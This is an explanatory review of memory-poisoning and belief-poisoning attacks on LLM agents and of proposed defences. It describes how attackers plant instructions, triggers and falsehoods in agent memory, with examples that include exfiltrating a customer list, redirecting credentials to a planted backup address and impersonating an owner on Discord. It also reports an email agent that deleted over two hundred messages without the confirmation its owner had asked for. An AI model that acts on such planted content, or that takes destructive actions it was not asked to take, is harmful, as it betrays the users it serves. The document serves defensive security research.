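# Defending human-facing LLM agents against manipulation of their beliefs and memory

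## How stored beliefs steer an agent, and how attackers reach them

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks with software tools. The model reads a request, picks a tool (such as a web browser, an inbox or a payment service), and uses the result to choose the next step. A human-facing agent, such as a personal assistant that handles email and calendars, does this for a person or in conversation with one. Many agents keep a long-term memory so that users don't have to repeat their preferences and project details in every session.

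That memory is mostly text, and the agent acts on it. If the text is wrong, the agent's answers and actions can go wrong too, perhaps weeks after the error got in. Here, an agent's belief is a claim that it treats as true when it answers or acts, usually because the claim is in its profile, memory or current context. The word implies nothing about inner experience. A belief-level attack makes an agent hold a false belief, whether or not it also gives the agent an instruction. One way to do this is memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or malicious content into the agent's long-term memory, where it affects later sessions.

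### The parts of an agent and the memory cycle

A language model works only from what it learned in training and from its context window, the text it processes at one time. An agent's context window includes its profile, the standing text that describes its role and the basic facts of its situation. The current conversation follows, along with any documents the user attaches and the results from each tool. The rest comes from long-term memory, where the agent saves information for later use. Some agents also save reflections there, which are notes about a finished step or session.

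*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memory by content. Factual memory holds preferences, policies and knowledge about the user's world. Experience memory records past actions and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds sets of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target because it directly governs what the agent does.

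An entry in any of these stores goes through the same cycle: the agent writes it, retrieves it later and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the cycle into two equations. A user sends an input U, which may include a document, and a writing function W adds entries to the memory store M:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the user sends a new input U′. A retrieval function R selects entries from the updated store, and the model G produces its response y from the new input and the selected entries together:

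y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The first input does not appear in the second equation. If U carried a malicious document, that document is no longer in the input when the harm occurs, so a defence that inspects only the current input cannot detect it.

Products differ in how they carry out each step. In some, the model itself saves information by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate model, often called a memory manager, extracts facts from the exchange afterwards. To retrieve memories, a product may find the entries most similar to the user's question, use a second model to select the relevant ones, or place the whole store in the context window.

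*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an office email assistant that follows this cycle. When a message or calendar invitation arrives, the assistant processes it and, without being asked, saves a summary, some extracted facts or the full text, depending on its design. When the user later asks it to write to a client, it looks up the address and the latest deadline in memory and drafts the message.

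Retrieval can also bring up entries that no query matched. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, traces one such case in a memory system called Memora. The search returned 12 facts, none of them poisoned, and the system then added 7 longer records linked to those facts, one of which contained the poison. In another trace, an agent built on the Letta framework saved an instruction from an email in session 1, in a part of its memory that Letta always shows to the model. The instruction was still at the top of the list just before session 20.

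There is direct evidence that the wording of an agent's stored notes affects its behavior. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers test the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. Other work covered by the survey found that a sufficiently prominent memory can override the user's explicit instruction and determine which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments.

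### Instructions, triggers and plain falsehoods

Indirect prompt injection, the older and better-known attack on agents, hides instructions in a web page, document or tool result that an agent reads while working for its user. In its one-session form, the malicious text must be in the context window each time the attacker wants an effect, and its influence ends with the session. Memory poisoning can influence later sessions after one successful write to the agent's memory. The attacker's entry can take several forms, some of which give a defender much more to look for than others.

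The memory attack most similar to prompt injection plants a hidden instruction in the agent's memory store. For example, a page might tell the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip a security check. The agent saves this as a preference and skips the check in every later session. The attack lasts longer than a one-session injection, but the text still contains a command that a filter could in principle recognise.

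A trigger-activated entry stays idle until a certain subject or phrase comes up. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) treats dormant entries as the hard case because they may sit in memory for many sessions before they have any effect. A one-session injection has to work on arrival, whereas someone watching the agent on the day a triggered entry is planted may see normal behaviour. By the time the trigger comes up, the source of the entry is no longer in the agent's context.

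*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example that combines an instruction with a trigger. While researching a task, an agent reads a web page that contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups are mentioned. The agent rewrites the page in its own words and saves the note. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups. The agent recalls what now looks like its own note and sends out the customer list. The rewriting is a case of laundering, which means making content from an untrusted source look trusted.

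A plain false statement in memory can mislead an agent even though it contains no instruction or trigger. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives the example of a user who has 20 Spotify playlists. The attacker gets a short, ordinary-looking exchange into memory in which the assistant tells the user that there are 15. When the user later asks how many playlists there are, the agent finds the false entry and answers 15. Prompt injection gets the model to obey text that it should have treated as information, whereas here the model uses the text as information, as its designers intended, but the information is false. Nothing in the wording distinguishes the false entry from a true one.

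A plain falsehood can cause a harmful action as well as a harmless mistake like the playlist error, and an instruction doesn't always cause something as serious as the customer list leak. Torres and colleagues describe an attack in which an email tells the assistant that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address as a fact. When the user asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

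### Who can write to an agent's memory

An attacker with access to the profile or the memory store can write to it directly. This access gives an attacker the most power but is the hardest to get, because it usually requires a compromised account, a breach of the host system or control over a data source that the agent already uses as its knowledge base. AgentPoison, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumed such access. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded over 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned. Direct access also lets an attacker change the text that tells the agent who it is dealing with, which is the belief that the Belief Poisoning Attack targets.

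An ordinary user has no such access but can talk to the agent. MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) showed that queries alone could lead an agent to store malicious reasoning records. This matters little for a private assistant used only by its owner, but more where several people or agents share a memory store. The basic weakness is older than today's agents. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023) paired personal remarks, such as a favourite ice-cream flavour, with pieces of misinformation and fed all 150 combinations to a chatbot's memory module. The resulting memory contained the misinformation in 76% of cases.

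The third kind of attacker never interacts with the agent directly, but writes a web page, an email, a shared document or a tool's output and waits for the agent to read it. Louck, Ouyang and Hou, and Dash and colleagues all build their threat models around this attacker, who cannot read or edit the store or pose as the user. Torres and colleagues argue that this attacker is more realistic for a personal assistant, because AgentPoison and MINJA both require access that an outsider would lack. They also distinguish strangers from insiders such as colleagues, contractors and vendors, who send the same kind of message but know the names and projects that make a false one convincing.

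A defence's success against one attacker is weak evidence that it will work against another. A defence that stops attacks from strangers' web pages may do nothing against someone who can edit the memory store. Some attackers send a fixed text, while adaptive attackers know the defence and change the attack to get past it.

### Four channels into the store

An outsider's text still has to get from the context window into memory. Dash and colleagues identify four channels for this, distinguished by what triggers the write and what determines the text the agent stores. They tested attacks through each channel on two open agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, using a benchmark of 3,240 cases. The last two columns give the share of attempts that left the attacker's content in memory. Where two figures appear, they tested two attacks on the same channel.

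| Channel | What sets off the write | What determines the stored text | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something, in content the agent reads | The request itself | 18.3%, 67.9% | 42.7%, 76.0% |
| System-prompt policy | Content that seems to fit a standing rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement under that rule | 8.3%, 31.7% | 64.5%, 73.3% |
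| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of the session | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement of what the procedure was | No such channel | 58.3% |

Only the first channel is a direct write, in which the agent follows an instruction in the text to store something. The higher figure in that row comes from a conditional request, which takes effect when the user gives a common affirmative reply. In the other channels the model selects what to keep, so the attacker has to make the false content look worth keeping. For the second channel, Dash and colleagues used fabricated facts (the lower figure) and fabricated records of past successes. For compaction, the process in which an agent condenses a long session into a summary, they repeated the false message across the material, and the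 summarising model treated repetition as a sign of importance. The fourth channel turns a completed task into a saved skill, including any step the attacker inserted.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap between them comes from their design. HERMES saves more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls the search tool. Because of that second difference, attacks that reached memory influenced a later session more often on HERMES (64.7%) than on OpenClaw (17.4%). Multiplying each attack's rate of reaching memory by its rate of influencing a later session, then averaging across attacks, gives a rough end-to-end success rate of 43% on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw.

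These figures come from a single model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also gave the agent the malicious text in a labelled block instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. The comparison between the agents is probably more reliable than either agent's absolute rate.

### How researchers measure the damage

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended result occurs, but studies define that result differently. Dash and colleagues count a success when the malicious content reaches memory, and report its later influence separately. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only when the agent carries out an unauthorised action in a later task. A rate of 50% under the first definition may be a much smaller danger than 50% under the second, so a ranking should not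 compare the two directly.

Karunanidhi points out a second weakness of attack success rate. Poisoned entries can push the true ones out of the retrieved set without convincing the agent of the attacker's version. The attack then counts as a failure even though the memory has become useless. Karunanidhi therefore measures utility retained, the share of its normal accuracy that a memory system keeps under attack.

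The playlist example comes from that experiment. Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a standard test of memory over long chat histories, and had a model write three short false exchanges for each. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the stored material. They contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not tune them against the retrieval system, but they reused the wording of the questions. For every question, a false entry ranked first in the search results. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the utility retained was 35% (0.300 ÷ 0.850). The attacker had to know roughly what the user would ask, which is plausible for an assistant with a known purpose but less so for a general one.

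The third measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. Evaluations need to report it alongside the detection rate because poisoned entries are rare. Suppose 1.2% of 10,000 entries are poisoned, and a filter catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It will catch 96 poisoned entries and flag 494 harmless ones, so about five in six of its alarms will be false. An agent that drops those harmless entries loses true information about its user, and neither the attack success rate nor the detection rate measures that loss.

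### The sleeper study, stage by stage

The most detailed test of the whole cycle is the sleeper memory poisoning study by Pulipaka and colleagues. Their attacker controls a document that the user gives to the assistant, but not the model, the memory store or any later conversation. The attacker tries to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files sent to a certain server. The researchers built 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned preferences, opinions or personal traits. In the other 200, it concerned actions that the agent might take with tools.

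They measured the stages separately. For the later stages, they placed the false memories in a store among harmless ones and opened a new session without the original document. The storage figures in the table are for assistants that save memories themselves. For the retrieval figures, a separate model chose which memories to bring into the new session. The later questions were all related to the subject of the false memory. The first figure in each cell is for preferences and traits, and the second is for actions.

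| Model | Stored | Retrieved, once stored | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4%, 97.0% | 94%, 98% | 42%, 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8%, 91.5% | 92%, 96% | 54%, 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2%, 6.5% | 91%, 94% | 69%, 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6%, 67.0% | 90%, 95% | 83%, 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0%, 81.0% | 91%, 95% | 78%, 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2%, 88.5% | 95%, 95% | 85%, 80% |

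The models differ most in how readily they store false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of the false memories about actions, and Pulipaka and colleagues observed that it often explicitly refused to save them. But once such a memory was stored and retrieved, the model acted on it in 60% of tests.

Whether the system retrieves a false memory depends on how relevant it is to the later question. When the question was unrelated to the false memory, the system retrieved it 3–8% of the time for preferences and traits and 13–18% for actions. Pulipaka and colleagues think a false memory works best when it resembles useful background, because the agent can then follow it and still appear to be doing what the user asked.

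The 60–89% for actions in the last column is a share of the cases in which retrieval had already succeeded. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes it as a share of successful injections, which the results table does not support. Pulipaka and colleagues report that, with all stages combined, attacks on related questions succeeded 41.0–73.9% of the time for preferences and traits and 3.0–66.0% for actions, depending on the model. For unrelated questions, the rate was 5% or less.

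The attack's wording accounted for part of this. One model wrote and revised the malicious text, and another criticised it. A simpler attack put a false claim inside an invented user review. When the models managed their own memory, this claim got into the memory of the two GPT models less than 5% of the time and never into that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the other three models, the simpler attack still worked in 62–79% of attempts to plant preferences and traits.

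Storage rates also depended on the memory system. They were lower for every model with a separate memory manager, which sees the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document. In a comparison of five managers on the same conversations, the share of false memories stored ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The attack therefore carries over to real products, but these rates are not estimates of how often it would work there, because the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

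Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They sent poisoned emails to five agent designs running on four language models. On average, about 98% of the poisoned messages got into memory, and about 60% later changed the agent's behaviour. Both teams tested attacks they had built themselves, and neither measured how often anybody tries this in practice.

### Attempts and accidents outside the laboratory

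Companies already try to plant favorable beliefs about themselves in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. Free software for adding such buttons was easy to find.

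Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft also names two further routes: instructions hidden in documents or emails, and prompts that users are persuaded to paste. The button creates a problem for defenders because, when the user clicks the link, the company's text enters through the user's channel, and a system that trusts everything in that channel will trust it.

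Stored beliefs can also go wrong without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), citing a report in The San Francisco Standard, describes a February 2026 case in which an email agent's owner had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it compacted its context, then deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. A scan for malicious entries would have found nothing, because the problem was a missing instruction.

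## Protecting what an agent believes about who it is dealing with

An agent may treat a person differently from a program, and its owner differently from a stranger. If that difference depends on stored text, an attacker can change the agent's behaviour by editing the text, without giving it a new instruction. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Belief Poisoning Attack, which targets one such stored belief, whether the agent is dealing with humans. In their simulation, agents that had treated humans even-handedly began to favour their own group after the attack suggested that no real humans were present. As defences, Wang and colleagues propose protected identity fields and a gate that checks identity claims before the agent stores them, but they tested only the gate.

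### Dividing points between two groups

The experiment uses the minimal-group task from social psychology. Researchers sort people into groups at random and ask them to divide rewards between two others. People often favour the member of their own group, even though the grouping is arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues ran the task with 64 agents, all using gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent's profile described it as a middle-school student in one of two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which gave some points to one student and some to another. The agent was told which group each recipient belonged to but not who they were, and it received no points from its own choice. When the recipients came from different groups, column 1 was best for the agent's own group, column 13 was best for the other, and a choice near column 7 was neutral.

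The researchers used three payoff designs, which differ in what the other group loses when the agent's own group gains.

| Payoff design | Column 1 (own group, other group) | Column 7 (own group, other group) |
|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12, −21 | 0, 0 |
| Equal-penalty | 18, 6 | 12, 12 |
| Half-penalty | 19, −14 | −2, −2 |

As baselines, agents also divided points between two members of their own group and between two members of the other group, since a general preference for fairness should affect those choices too. Wang and colleagues counted a bias only when the mean column in mixed trials was significantly lower than in both baselines. For example, under half-penalty payoffs, an agent called Student 32 chose column 7 for both kinds of same-group pair and mentioned fairness. For a mixed pair, it chose column 1, which gave 19 points to its own group and took 14 from the other, saying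 it wanted to support its own side.

The next table gives the mean column in mixed trials. The baseline means all lay between 6.47 and 7.41.

| Setting | Double-penalty | Equal-penalty | Half-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Other group described as human, no attack | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Same, with the profile attack | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Same, with the memory attack | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
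| Same, with both attacks | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Same, with both attacks and the gate | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.70 |

Agents favoured their own group in all three designs when both groups consisted of agents. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Swapping the two rows of the equal-penalty design reversed the column numbers but did not change the pattern, so a preference for low numbers alone does not explain it.

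Wang and colleagues read this as a risk that AI agents will side with one another against people. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the word "human" removed a preference the agents otherwise showed. The agents were playing schoolchildren in arbitrary groups, so they may have been loyal to a group label rather than to AI systems as such.

### The attack and the belief probe

The attacker in this study can write to the agent's profile and memory but cannot alter the language model. Wang and colleagues mention three such direct-access attackers: a malicious platform operator, compromised software between the agent and its data, and an outside party trusted to configure the agent.

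The profile attack adds a standing notice that the whole study is a simulation and that the word "human" is part of the scenario. In the memory attack, the attacker adds a sentence to the reflection the agent writes after each trial, casting doubt on whether live humans are present. The agent later reads that sentence as its own observation.

The researchers used a belief probe to find effective sentences. After a short run of trials, they asked the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how likely it was that at least one of its counterparts was a real human taking part in real time. Sentences that lowered this number were useful to the attacker. A defender could ask the same question to monitor an agent. The attack also worked with untuned sentences, which lowered the mean column to 4.38 under equal-penalty payoffs and 3.76 under half-penalty payoffs.

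The profile attack alone had a small effect that faded over the run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent reconsidered whether a human might be present. The memory attack renewed the false belief after every trial, and its effect lasted.

The size of the effect also depended heavily on the payoffs. Under double-penalty payoffs, where favouring one's own group lowers the combined total, even the combined attack moved the mean only about one column from the baselines. Under half-penalty payoffs, going from column 7 to column 1 raises the combined total from −4 to 5, so an agent trying to increase that total would also have a reason to choose column 1. The equal-penalty design is the easiest to interpret because columns 1 and 7 both total 24. There the combined attack moved the mean by almost four columns, from 6.72 to 2.88.

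Wang and colleagues explain the results by proposing that the model favours its own group by default, and that a learned norm of care towards humans suppresses this bias as long as the model believes humans are involved. If so, a successful attack should make the agent treat humans the way it treats other agents. In two of the three designs the effect went further (2.88 against 4.17, and 2.22 against 2.84), so something besides the loss of the norm probably contributed.

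One possible explanation is that the injected text changed two beliefs at once, by telling the agent that no humans were present and suggesting that it was in a scripted study where nothing was real. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that the second kind of information can strongly affect a model's behaviour. Bose gave language models a classic conformity test, in which several scripted peers give the same wrong answer to an easy question. On the textbook version, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the peers when the prompt described a routine task, but followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the famous experiment. Two Llama models showed almost no such change. Bose also cites earlier research in which models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often on prompts they recognised as unreal.

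Wang and colleagues did not run the cleaner experiment of telling the agent that its counterpart is a program in a real transaction. Their results tables also omit probe scores, so readers cannot check whether the agents that doubted most also discriminated most. If the belief that "this is only a test" drives the behaviour, a defence that protects the agent's belief about human presence will address only part of the problem.

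### Identity fields outside the editable text

To defend the profile, Wang and colleagues propose moving its important facts out of ordinary text and into a few protected fields kept by the agent framework (the software that runs the model, its memory and its tools). For example, one field would record whether a human may be present, and another would record where the information about the counterpart's identity came from. The framework would fill these fields from account metadata, check them at the start of each episode and restore the verified values if they had changed unexpectedly. The safeguards for humans would then depend on these fields rather than on the profile text.

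Nobody has tested this design on the Belief Poisoning Attack, so its likely benefits are inferred from who can change which data. Moving a belief into a protected field protects it only if different people control the field and the profile text. The design should therefore help against an outside party who can change the profile text but not the fields. It may help against compromised software in the middle if the check runs somewhere that software cannot reach. It does little against a malicious platform operator, who can probably change the fields and the "verified" values along with the profile.

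If the framework lacks reliable information about whether a human is present, a sensible default is to assume that one may be. In the allocation task, mistaking a program for a person does almost no harm, while mistaking a person for a program removes the safeguard.

No such default exists for deciding who an agent's owner is, because treating a stranger as the owner hands over control and treating the owner as a stranger makes the agent useless. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a live Discord server for two weeks, with email accounts, persistent files and unrestricted command-line access, and let twenty researchers interact with them. One researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent refused their privileged requests in the channel where it had already flagged their behaviour as suspicious. The researcher then opened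 a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier history. It inferred from the name and tone that it was talking to its owner, and began preparing a system shutdown.

*Agents of Chaos* suggests a practical version of a verified identity field, in which the agent's system instructions would include the owner's permanent Discord user ID as well as the display name. Anybody can copy a display name, but Discord assigns the ID and the user cannot change it. The paper describes this as a partial fix. An ID identifies an account, so it does not help if someone else has taken over that account. The agent also has to receive the sender's ID from Discord, not from the text of a message.

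Other beliefs about identity don't have a value that anyone can verify. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, describes an attack on the file where OpenClaw keeps facts about its owner. The attacker adds a web address to the file as the owner's backup location. When the owner later asks the agent to copy its access credentials to the backup, the agent sends them to the attacker. It still recognises that credentials are sensitive, but it believes the owner has approved the destination.

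A framework could restore the owner's user ID after such an attack, because Discord or another service holds the true value. But no outside log records whom the owner wants to trust with backups. The owner might have changed the backup address, and automatically restoring the old one would undo a legitimate change. Restoring verified values therefore suits a few stable facts. For trusted contacts and destinations, the framework would need the owner to confirm any change.

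### A gate for identity claims

The second proposal is a gate that scans text the agent is about to save for identity claims that no trusted channel has verified. Wang and colleagues say the gate could rewrite such a claim as a note of uncertainty, keep the entry out of later retrieval, or give the entry less weight. Their prototype rewrites the claim. It checks both profile text and reflections, so it covers both halves of the attack.

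Suppose an agent finishes a trial and writes that it gave both students the same number of points because that seemed fair. Before the framework saves the reflection, the attacker adds a sentence claiming that all the counterparts are simulated. The gate checks both sentences and keeps the agent's account of the trial, but it deletes the added sentence because it makes an unverified claim about identity. The gate replaces it with a note saying that the agent cannot verify who its counterparts are through this interface and "will follow the task-provided labels in this trial". The framework then saves the account and the note, and the agent reads both before a later decision.

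Wang and colleagues tested the gate against the combined profile and memory attacks. The mean columns in the double-, equal- and half-penalty designs were 6.02, 2.88 and 2.22 without the gate, and 6.89, 6.96 and 6.70 with it. With the gate, no difference from the baselines was statistically significant. The shifts in the equal- and half-penalty designs are too large to be noise, so the gate clearly weakened this attack. Wang and colleagues describe it as a minimal prototype and do not claim it is a complete defence.

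The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence that no bias remained. Under half-penalty payoffs with the gate, agents averaged 6.70 in mixed trials and 6.82 when both recipients came from their own group, with standard errors of 0.44 and 0.37. If the two means are independent, the gap between them is uncertain by about 1.1 columns either way. The data would therefore be consistent with a remaining bias of one column, which is close to the 1.25-column gap that the profile attack alone produced in the same design.

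Some of the significance marks for the smaller effects are also hard to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues mark the profile attack's effect under double-penalty payoffs as significant at the 1% level, but the mixed and own-group means (6.53 and 6.97) are only about 1.5 standard errors apart if they are independent. A test that compared each agent with itself could explain the reported significance, but they describe their tests only as standard group-wise comparisons.

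The gate's close fit to the attack is another reason for doubt. The same team designed both, and the gate checks for the same claim that the attack makes. The researchers tuned the injected sentences against an undefended agent and did not retune them after adding the gate. An attacker who knew about the gate could keep only the sentences that got past it. The published result therefore covers an attacker who doesn't know about the gate.

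Such an attacker might easily find wording that the gate misses. The examples of claims that the gate detects are flat assertions, such as a statement that no real humans are present. The attack's sentences were mostly hedged, because the researchers had asked for mild uncertainty when they rewrote the weak ones. One example comments on how scripted the trials seem, and another mentions a lack of evidence for a live human. A scanner that looked only for assertions would let both through, but the second could be an honest observation by an agent that cannot tell whether a human is present.

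The gate still worked in the test, perhaps because it detected hedged claims too, or because it detected enough of the others. Wang and colleagues do not report how many sentences it detected, or whether it used a list of phrases or a second language model, which would matter a lot to anyone building one.

They also don't report running the gate without an attack, so they give no false positive rate. A working assistant has good reasons to store claims about identity, such as that a bot answers a supplier's support address or that a new colleague now handles invoices. Many of these claims are true but are not backed by a trusted channel. In the experiment, all the counterparts were simulated, including the ones the researchers described as human, so the injected belief was correct. The gate removed it anyway because it tests whether a claim has been verified, not whether it is true. That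 is reasonable for a safeguard, but an ordinary assistant would lose some accurate memories.

### A note of uncertainty as a defence against uncertainty

Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias against humans returns when agents become unsure whether a counterpart is really human. But their gate stores a note in which the agent states that it cannot verify who its counterparts are, and this note did not bring the bias back. This suggests that doubt alone is not enough to do so.

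The most likely explanation is the rest of the note, in which the agent resolves to follow the labels in the task. Those labels described the other group as human. The profile attack had tried to undermine them by presenting the word "human" as part of a scenario, and the note restores the agent's trust in them. Another possibility is that the bias came from the positive suggestion that the study was scripted, which the gate removed, rather than from doubt. The published test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the full note with one that only expressed uncertainty, and with simple deletion of the claim, would show which part of the defense reduces the bias.

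If the gate works because of the labels, the agent now trusts its labels instead of its memory. That was safe in the experiment because the researchers wrote the labels and the attacker could not change them. In a deployed agent, the label may be a display name, a line in a forwarded email or a field that another program filled in. The impostor on the Discord server changed a label of this kind, and a stored reminder to follow the labels would have made the agent there easier to fool.

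An attacker who controls the label could exploit the gate. An unverified identity claim triggers the note, so the attacker can plant one to make the agent store a reminder to trust the label. The memory attack added a sentence to every reflection, and repetition was part of its strength. The gate could similarly lead the agent to store the same reminder after every trial.

The two proposed defences would work together better than the prototype suggests. If the framework stored the counterpart's identity in a protected field, the note could direct the agent to that field instead of any label that came with the task. If the field were empty, the note could tell the agent to assume that a human may be present. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would still depend on preventing the attacker from changing the field.

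### Later work on the bias

No independent replication of the human label's effect, the attack or the gate appears to have been published by October 2026. Related experiments do show models treating humans and AI differently, though in other ways. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used a number-guessing game in which the best guess depends on what the other players will guess. The researchers varied whether the prompt called the opponents humans or AI models, and concluded that the models position themselves as more rational than humans. A mistaken label could therefore change an agent's strategy even when the agent has no group to favour.

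A preference can also arise without any belief about identity. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between pairs of products, one with an advertisement written by a human and the other with one written by a language model. Without being told who had written each advertisement, the models tended to choose the product with the machine-written one, and did so more often than human judges who also chose blind. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for text from the chooser's own model. This looks more like a preference for a style than loyalty. Protected fields and an identity gate would not affect it, because there is no stored claim to correct.

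The closest follow-up, Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which cites Wang and colleagues, tests the group bias itself on newer models. It uses a point-sharing game with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Chen points out that in every published study of this kind, agents gave up nothing by favouring their group. This is also true of Wang and colleagues' task. When Chen let agents keep points for themselves, the effect of a bare group label on gpt-4o-mini fell from 2.72 points out of 10 to 1.53. The label had practically no effect on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in either version. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, it had no effect when agents couldn't keep points and an effect of 0.42 points when they could.

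These numbers make it doubtful that the Belief Poisoning Attack would have the same effect on a current model, since such a model may have little default bias for the attack to release. The question is still open because Chen used arbitrary group names and never described one group as human. Refusals could also make replication difficult. In Bose's minimal-group trials, gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to divide the points, and did so more often in some conditions than in others, which distorts comparisons among the remaining answers.

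Chen's other main result concerns memory. Chen gave agents invented records of ten earlier rounds in which each group had favoured its own members, then hid the group labels and asked the agents to divide points. Gpt-4o-mini favoured its own group by 5.73 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 5.74. GPT-6 Astra favoured its own group by 5.61 points, although it had divided points evenly in almost every live game. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.83 points. When the invented records showed the agents' own group favouring the other group, all the models favoured the other group too.

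An attacker who can write to an agent's memory could plant a record that lists only who gave how many points to whom. The record would make no claim about whether anyone is human, so a gate that scans for identity claims would find none to block. Nobody has yet tested whether describing the other group as human would still protect them once the agent had read such a record.

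## Screening content before it is stored

The identity gate checks for one kind of claim in text that an agent is about to save. A general screen examines every new entry and blocks, flags or rewrites the suspicious ones. Screening before storage is attractive because the agent can't retrieve a false belief it never stored. The checks range from a sentence in the system prompt, which adds almost no overhead, to a language model that judges each entry. They catch many entries that contain commands but have done badly on entries that are simply false.

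### Storage policies and selective memory

The simplest first line of defence, according to Dash and colleagues, is a precise, narrow written policy on what the agent may store. OpenClaw's default prompt is vague, telling the agent to save information that is relevant or important. A narrower policy might allow only the user's language, time zone and current projects, and exclude anything the agent has read on a web page.

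The evidence for narrow policies is indirect. Fabricated facts got into OpenClaw's memory much less often than into HERMES's, which Dash and colleagues attribute to OpenClaw's more conservative storage policy. But the two agents differ in other ways too, and the researchers did not test two policies on the same agent. A policy's effectiveness also depends on the model that interprets it, and an attacker can write a false fact that seems to fit the policy.

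Even without a security policy, many memory products use a model to pick out the important facts from a conversation and rewrite them as short notes. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) tested in *MemPoison* whether this selection keeps attacks out. They gave each agent 2,000 harmless entries and compared plain storage, which keeps every exchange word for word, with three selective systems. They also built an attack, called MemPoison, to get past selective storage. The table gives attack success rates for a personal assistant.

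| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

Selective storage greatly weakened the two older attacks. AgentPoison attaches a trigger phrase to unrelated malicious content, and the extracting model often dropped the phrase, reworded it or stored it as a separate fact. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) also found that AgentPoison's entries were never retrieved after Mem0 reworded them. MemPoison presents the trigger and the false content as one coherent fact, so the model keeps them together.

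The protection against older attacks was therefore a side effect of those attacks' awkward wording. Malicious content without a trigger got into the three selective systems in 87–100% of attempts. These systems store what seems important, and a false statement can seem as important as a true one.

The choice of model matters more when the model that answers also decides what to store. Wang, Chen and Yang also attacked Hermes Agent, the system that Dash and colleagues call HERMES, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. Claude Opus 4.6 stored it in 20% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 83% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88%. The other four models stored it every time. In a separate test, where another system handled storage and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from the stored entries, the attack succeeded 88% of the time.

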